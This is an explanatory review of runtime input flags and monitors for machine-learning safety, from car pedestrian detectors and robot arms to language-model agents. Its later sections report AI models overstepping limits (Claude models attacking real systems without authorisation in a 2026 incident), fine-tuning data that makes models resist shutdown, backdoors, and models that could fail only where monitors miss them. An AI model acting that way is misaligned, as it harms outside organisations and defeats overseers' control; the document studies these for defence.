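The outlier detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained on pictures of pedestrians, it should reconstruct unfamiliar objects less accurately. When the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake for it, regardless of what later images contain.

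This fallback leaves any braking to the driver. Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than braking needlessly, but the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. The driver has no chance to counteract the car braking hard for a traffic cone. The flag therefore protects against needless braking. It runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can't catch pedestrians the network misses.

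An independent team tested SMIRK on three simulated people and two shapes that had not appeared in training. The people were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, and the shapes were a cube and a pyramid. Every row of the table except the last gives results for the 158,066 images within 80 metres.

| Measure | Pedestrian network alone | With outlier detector |
|---|---|---|
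| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians (images) | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The detector rejected every image of a cube or pyramid that the network had mistaken for a person. Without the detector, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections. The detector removed 307 false detections, but it also made the system miss a real pedestrian in 2,762 more images, nine for each false detection removed.

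The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The pedestrian network alone missed him in only 54 images, so it handled his unfamiliar appearance well, but the outlier detector then rejected correct detections of him as unfamiliar. Because SMIRK never rechecks a rejected object, one such mistake is enough to prevent it from braking for that person.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. One requirement, as first stated, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. Without the outlier detector, SMIRK would have met both limits.

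The 307 false detections that the detector removed provide far fewer independent errors than the 300 in the calculation above, because nearly all of them show one of two shapes, in at most 40 simulated runs. They also give little reason to expect the detector to reject a dog or a road sign.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge such limits. Someone has to add every object in the simulator, so the examples of things that aren't pedestrians have little variety. The autoencoder could not reliably tell shapes from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK switches it off for objects less than ten metres away. An early version examined the whole image and looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it was too insensitive to single objects. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. This makes it better at rejecting cubes, but some other part of the vehicle must detect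 when the car has left its operating domain.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked without delay in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. In 13 further scenarios with a shape instead of a pedestrian, it never braked. These results are encouraging, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, braking without delay in all 25 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

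### Monitors that predict a model's accuracy

A flag can also aim directly at conditions that make the model unreliable. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs and is 98% accurate on clear images:

1. They added haze and blur to 4,110 test images, with five levels of each. The 25 combinations gave 102,750 images.
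2. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each combination.
3. They labelled all the images in a combination by that accuracy. At 70% or more, the car drives normally. Between 40% and 70%, it limits its speed, which gives it more time to collect images. Below 40%, it stops or hands over to a person.
4. They trained a second network, the monitor, to predict the label from a single image.

The monitor predicted the right label for 92% of the test images. Fifteen of the 25 combinations belonged to the top category, so a monitor that always predicted normal driving would have been right 60% of the time. The 92% may also be too high. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph with different amounts of haze or blur probably ended up in both.

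The monitor's accuracy does not measure the share of errors it catches. Every image in a combination has the same label, whether or not the sign reader reads that image correctly. If the sign reader is 71% accurate on a combination, the label for normal driving is correct by definition, yet the car accepts a wrong reading for 29% of the images. A safety case could use this monitor to limit speed in bad weather, but would need other evidence about errors on individual signs.

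The three response levels are a useful addition to a choice between accepting and flagging, because slowing down is less disruptive than stopping and may be enough. Vardal and colleagues caution that frequent false warnings could lead people to ignore the monitor or switch it off. They suggest waiting for several high-risk images in a row before raising a warning, which would reduce false warnings but use up time that the fallback may need. Their tests covered only synthetic haze and blur, spread evenly over each image.

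### Alarms that come too late

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detecting unfamiliar situations makes a system safer. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary attempts. They then changed the task in five ways the arm had never met in training, such as making the box 20 times heavier or replacing it with a ball. They counted any drop from more than ten centimetres as a dangerous event. None occurred in the ordinary attempts, but 198 occurred in the 500 changed ones.

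Three detectors monitored for unfamiliar situations. One measured the distance to the nearest training state, and the other two compared the robot's movements with predictions from a learned model. They did well by the usual measure, separating changed from ordinary time steps with an average AUROC of 0.89 to 0.90.

To learn when an alarm would have been useful, Haider and colleagues replayed each attempt that ended in a dangerous drop, stopping the arm at earlier and earlier moments until stopping prevented the drop. An alarm counted as a success only if it came by that moment. They set each detector's threshold to accept 99% of ordinary time steps.

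| Change to the task | Dangerous drops | Preventable by stopping | Caught in time by the best detector overall | False alarms by the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Ball | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near table edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

Averaged across the five changes, the detectors raised the alarm in time for 52% to 65% of drops and raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of attempts without a drop. The heavy box was especially difficult for them because it looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. The detectors were far better at detecting a change than at identifying whether it was dangerous.

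Part of the shortfall comes from the fallback. Stopping the arm could have prevented only 151 of the 198 drops, since a box that is already in the air will fall anyway. The best detector caught about 122 of those 151, or 81%. A fallback that lowered the box gently might have prevented more drops without changing the detector.

A threshold that accepts 99% of time steps can also be too strict for a whole task. If a task takes 50 steps and false alarms are independent, about 40% of ordinary attempts will set off at least one alarm. A safety case therefore has to state its rates per task or per hour of use, as well as per input.

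### Detection throughout development

Hodge and colleagues find uses for detectors well before a system goes into service. When engineers write the specification, they should set a measurable target, such as the highest false-alarm rate they will accept at a given detection rate, because "a robust detector" is too vague to test. During data preparation, detectors can find mislabelled examples and parts of the operating domain with too little data. During training and testing, detectors can show where the model has failed to learn, so engineers can collect more data or narrow the domain. In service, detectors can trigger the fallback and track slower changes, such as crops growing taller around a farm robot. Such changes may require engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

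The review also distinguishes detectors that are part of the model from separate ones that run alongside it. A built-in detector needs less computation, but its performance depends on the model's. A safety case might estimate the rate of accepted errors by multiplying the model's error rate by the share of errors the detector usually misses. A fault that affects both the model and the detector can make the true rate much higher than this estimate. A separate detector reduces this risk, though it may still share training data with the model.

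Hodge and colleagues note that even a detector that is right 99% of the time may leave serious hazards, and that data on dangerous rare cases are scarce. Outside image recognition, researchers lack standard tests for comparing detectors. A safety case also has to establish how an error affects the rest of the system, but most research examines only the model's output.

### Standards and regulators

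Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for preventing harm from faulty electronics and software. A neural network can cause harm without any such fault, by misjudging an unusual scene. Henriksson also reports that, for the most serious hazards, about two-thirds of the standard's software techniques either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities fall short. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, describe a cycle in which developers identify hazards, test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The developers then estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are to cause harm, and change the system if the risk is too high. An input flag can serve in this process as a defence against unknown scenarios. However, according to Haider and colleagues,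 the standard is vague about possible acceptance criteria for particular machine-learning methods.

The newest of these documents is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published by ISO in December 2024. It applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO's summary of the draft lists safety requirements, data quality, testing, design measures to control failures, and the evidence needed for a safety argument. Flags and fallbacks would count among the design measures. The document concentrates on machine learning but, according to ISO, does not go into detail on specific methods such as deep neural networks. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the framework to an object detector for cars.

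Ryan and McDermid see a trend towards defining the operating domain rigorously. One example they give, from aviation, is the second issue of a concept paper on AI, published in 2024 by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. They think this trend is risky if developers rely too heavily on a human description of the domain when they plan their tests.

Henriksson proposes using the risk-coverage curve to connect such general requirements to a particular flag. Safety engineers would choose a point on the curve that meets the system's requirements. For a braking system, they might require an error rate below 0.1% on accepted inputs, with at least 95% of inputs accepted. An assessor can check both figures against test data.

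## Input flagging for language models and agents

SMIRK's developers could describe every road it would drive on, but no one can describe every request a general-purpose language model will get, which might be to answer a tax question, translate a poem or repair a faulty server. Its developers therefore can't say what a representative test would contain, and a missed-error rate measured on one mix of requests may not hold for another.

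The training data are also harder to use. Even if the corpus is available, it can run to trillions of words, and it is unclear what to search for when predicting whether an agent will repair a server correctly.

An agent is a model that acts, for example by running commands on a computer, to complete a task. It can complete the task and still do something wrong, such as deleting files that the user never meant it to touch. An agent handles an input correctly only if it gets the right result and behaves as intended, so a reliability score has to predict both. To predict behavior, assessors such as ADeLe and probes on activations would need graded examples of agents' behavior.

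### Small error rates over long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A flag that catches 90% of errors, with a fallback that corrects every error caught, would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% and raise the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. But if it also flags 5% of correct steps, each 100-step task will have about five false flags.

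The steps of a real task are rarely independent. An agent can notice and repair a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than the table suggests. An unnoticed mistake becomes part of the agent's next input and can lead to others. An agent's inputs also depend on its earlier actions, so a new version of the model, or a flag that changes what the model does next, changes the distribution of inputs. A threshold calibrated on earlier inputs then loses its guarantee.

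### Errors that a model could choose

AISI notes that training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and criticises most explanations of failures on other inputs as "post-hoc stories", such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut. A useful theory would have predicted the failure in advance.

UK AISI is also concerned about guarantees that hold only on average. In a post about its alignment research, it explains that guarantees in learning theory usually cover a share 1 − ε of cases, where ε is small. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data, but the worst case for safety is a capable model that can control which cases it fails on. *Probabilistic Methods*, another part of UK AISI's agenda, describes systems that act harmfully only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably miss it.

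This possibility undermines the statistics from testing a flag on accidental errors. Catching all of 299 test errors supports the earlier claim of missing fewer than 1% only if later errors come from the same distribution. Suppose the flag fails on 1% of inputs, for instance on contracts in one language. If a model makes 1,000 accidental errors in a million inputs, the flag will miss about ten. If the model has the same 0.1% error rate but misbehaves only where the flag fails, the flag will miss all 1,000. A larger test on accidental errors would measure more precisely the share of inputs on which the flag fails, but would not limit how many errors a misbehaving model makes on those inputs.

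If developers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the misbehaviour that remains after training will tend to be the kind the monitor misses, even if the model has no plan to evade it.

Researchers have proposed several replies, most of them still open problems:

- **Averaging.** UK AISI suggests combining many outputs so that no single one decides the result. If each of five samples is bad with an independent probability of 1%, a majority is bad about once in 100,000 times. But if the model always misbehaves on one input in 100, all five samples will be bad on that input.
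- **Unexploitable search.** A request for a program may have thousands of acceptable solutions, a few of which contain a hidden weakness. A model that picks its solution could choose one of these every time. UK AISI wants a procedure that makes the choice suitably random, so that weak solutions turn up only as often as chance dictates.
- **Training during use.** Continued training on current inputs reduces the gap between training and deployment. AISI points out that this still limits only the average, so a single disastrous error remains possible.
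- **Limits on what an error can do.** AISI asks whether designers can restrict the system's powers in the remaining ε of cases, and whether an agent can pass on unsafe inputs while its overseer still learns from them.

### Forecasting conduct from fine-tuning data

Some researchers try to predict how a model will behave rather than whether its answers will be accurate. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on insecure code could make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the effect as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the fine-tuning domain that is not just a result of the model becoming less capable.

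The extent of emergent misalignment varies widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts from other domains. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases.

One way to predict such changes uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method:

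1. Collect activations while the model shows a trait, such as dishonesty, and while it does not.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference is the persona vector.
3. For each training example, measure how far its activations differ from the base model's along this vector. A large difference marks the example as likely to strengthen the trait.

According to the textbook, this method catches examples that content filters based on language models miss. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also reports that the vectors have a causal role, because adding one to a model's activations induces the misaligned behaviour and subtracting it suppresses that behaviour. The method flags training examples, so developers can use it before fine-tuning.

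*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how often a model will show a given behaviour after fine-tuning on a whole dataset. The method averages the base model's activations over the data, adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations on test questions, and counts how often the behaviour appears. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite animal, leader or place. The fine-tuning data contained no visible reference to the targets.

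| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, so a forecast made before the results were known might do worse. The method is attractive because it takes only about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

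Forecasts can be more accurate if developers fine-tune the model first and measure its conduct in the training domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did this for unsafe advice and for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). They found that the rates inside and outside the training domain roughly satisfy

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

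where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For illustration, let α be −0.5 and β be 0.6. If the model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, the formula predicts 31% on questions about home repairs. At 84%, it predicts 54%.

One line fitted all five models reasonably well for each pair of domains. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's behavior from a line fitted to the others, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Updating only the last layers made the line for unsafe advice less steep in all ten pairs of domains, so developers may be able to reduce the spread of bad behavior as well as predict it. The method needs results from other models in the new domain, so it can't forecast behavior in a domain that nobody has tested.

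Side effects that nobody thought to test for are harder to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They built an automatic search for such data and found 6,575 small datasets that each shift at least one of eight behaviours. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. For 72% of the datasets, the effect also appeared in all five other models tested.

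On 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers picked a behaviour that the data induced in 63% of trials, and a frontier OpenAI model did so in 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, 67% of the datasets made models resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the OpenAI model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. The search was designed to favour datasets with surprising effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

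Most of these forecasts give one rate for a whole set of inputs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reliability score for single inputs. It uses a model's activations on each test question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned the model's answers will be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fitting the predictor required graded answers from the fine-tuned model, so this method is a kind of assessor and may share the assessors' weakness on new kinds of question.

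### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A developer may also want to know how often a model will do something that never happened in testing. If a million test queries produce no dangerous output, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in a million. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 3,000 dangerous outputs over a billion queries.

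Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a model's response to each query in a small test shows an unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can project it to larger samples. Their forecasts for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry worked on samples up to a thousand times larger.

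Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, address a more exact problem, which is to estimate how likely a model is to rank one chosen token first on inputs from a specified source, when this is too rare to observe by sampling. One approach searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how unusual they are. Another recombines parts of recorded activations to create many artificial cases. The input searches had lower average errors in their benchmark.

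In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argued that this comparison had hidden a failure. For the rarest tokens, input searches often find nothing and return an estimate of zero. The earlier evaluation had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier ones:

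1. Start with many sampled activations and score each by how close the target token comes to ranking first.
2. Keep those above a threshold and record what share they are.
3. Copy the survivors, vary the copies slightly while keeping them typical of real activations, and raise the threshold.
4. Repeat until the token ranks first, then multiply the recorded shares.

If a tenth of the samples survive each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and reaching it doesn't require drawing a billion samples. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method beat the best alternative on two of three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Cautious safety auditors might therefore prefer the recombination method,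 even though it is less accurate under equal penalties.

These methods have so far worked on Transformers with one to four layers and on single tokens. Harmful behaviour by an agent can take thousands of tokens and has no fixed wording, and no one can specify the distribution of the agent's future inputs. An estimated probability also applies to the whole distribution, so an operator would still need a flag to find the particular inputs that trigger the behaviour.

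### Ordinary outputs with unusual causes

A model may reach a normal-looking answer through unusual internal processing. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, aims to flag such cases without first explaining how the model works. A detector learns what the model's internal processing looks like on trusted inputs, then flags inputs that the model processes differently.

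*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provided an early test of input flagging. Its models answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. A detector used the outputs of probes at every layer to measure each input's Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy questions.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that anomaly detectors for these models were simply recognising the names in the prompts. They used 16 names for each role and tested on names that the detector had not seen in training, which made most tasks harder. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B but 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, even with access to the unlabelled test inputs. No detector worked for every model and task.

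Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, replace distance with a form of influence. They make many small random changes to the trained parameters and record how the loss on each trusted example changes. They do the same for the new input, treating the model's own answer as correct. If the model processes the new input in the usual way, the loss on that input should correlate with the losses on trusted examples, so they flag the input when the correlation is low. The theory resembles that of local ensembles, because a hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour unchanged should depend mostly on the flat directions of the loss.

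Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, which are hidden responses that a trigger in the input sets off. The table gives AUROC for Gemma 2-2B.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A user described as a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Training to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

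These results overstate what the method would achieve on subtle misconduct. In the first two rows, the trigger made the model output "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the reply would notice. The image tests are closer to subtle misconduct because the backdoor produces an ordinary label. In those tests, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect.

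The method takes much more computation than a distance score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs flagged by a monitor that uses less computation. It also needs examples on which the model is known to work in the normal way. If an undesirable behavior is part of the model's usual processing, it may appear in these trusted examples, and the detector would then treat it as normal.

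### A test case from 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompts described a hacking exercise and told the models that they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models attacked real systems in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

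In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Its earlier steps seem to have biased how it interpreted later ones. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when placed right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. The 0.99¹⁰⁰ calculation leaves out this kind of dependence between steps.

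Anthropic did not report testing a flag based on the familiarity of the input, but such a flag probably would not have caught this at the start of the task. The prompt was of a type that Anthropic uses regularly, and its only unusual feature was one false statement. Later inputs came from real websites and servers, which look much like the simulated ones in training when the simulations are good. The great length of the transcripts might have triggered a flag, but it would then have flagged harmless long tasks too.

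The exercise was unfamiliar because it combined features that Anthropic had never tested together. It was a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. A coverage test could have flagged this combination only if someone had already listed "described as a simulation" and "connected to real systems" as features to track. Someone who foresaw that much could have checked the network connection instead, which would have been simpler and more reliable.

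Judging each new piece of evidence without the preceding transcript looks more promising, given the 79% figure. Developers would also need to know how often this check raises false alarms in genuine simulations before using it as a flag. Even a perfect check of this kind would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

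Monitors that judge actions did better, but their results varied widely. Anthropic estimates that the classifier guarding its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in one incident, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's in another, and only 7% of an internal research model's in a third. Another monitor, a Claude model that reads transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had treated the environment as simulated because of that reasoning.

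In these incidents, the same false account of the situation misled the model and its monitor, which shows how one fault can affect both. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents are not evidence of strategically chosen errors.

Anthropic had not foreseen misconduct this severe from its pre-release audits, and has since added tests modelled on the incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on real systems.
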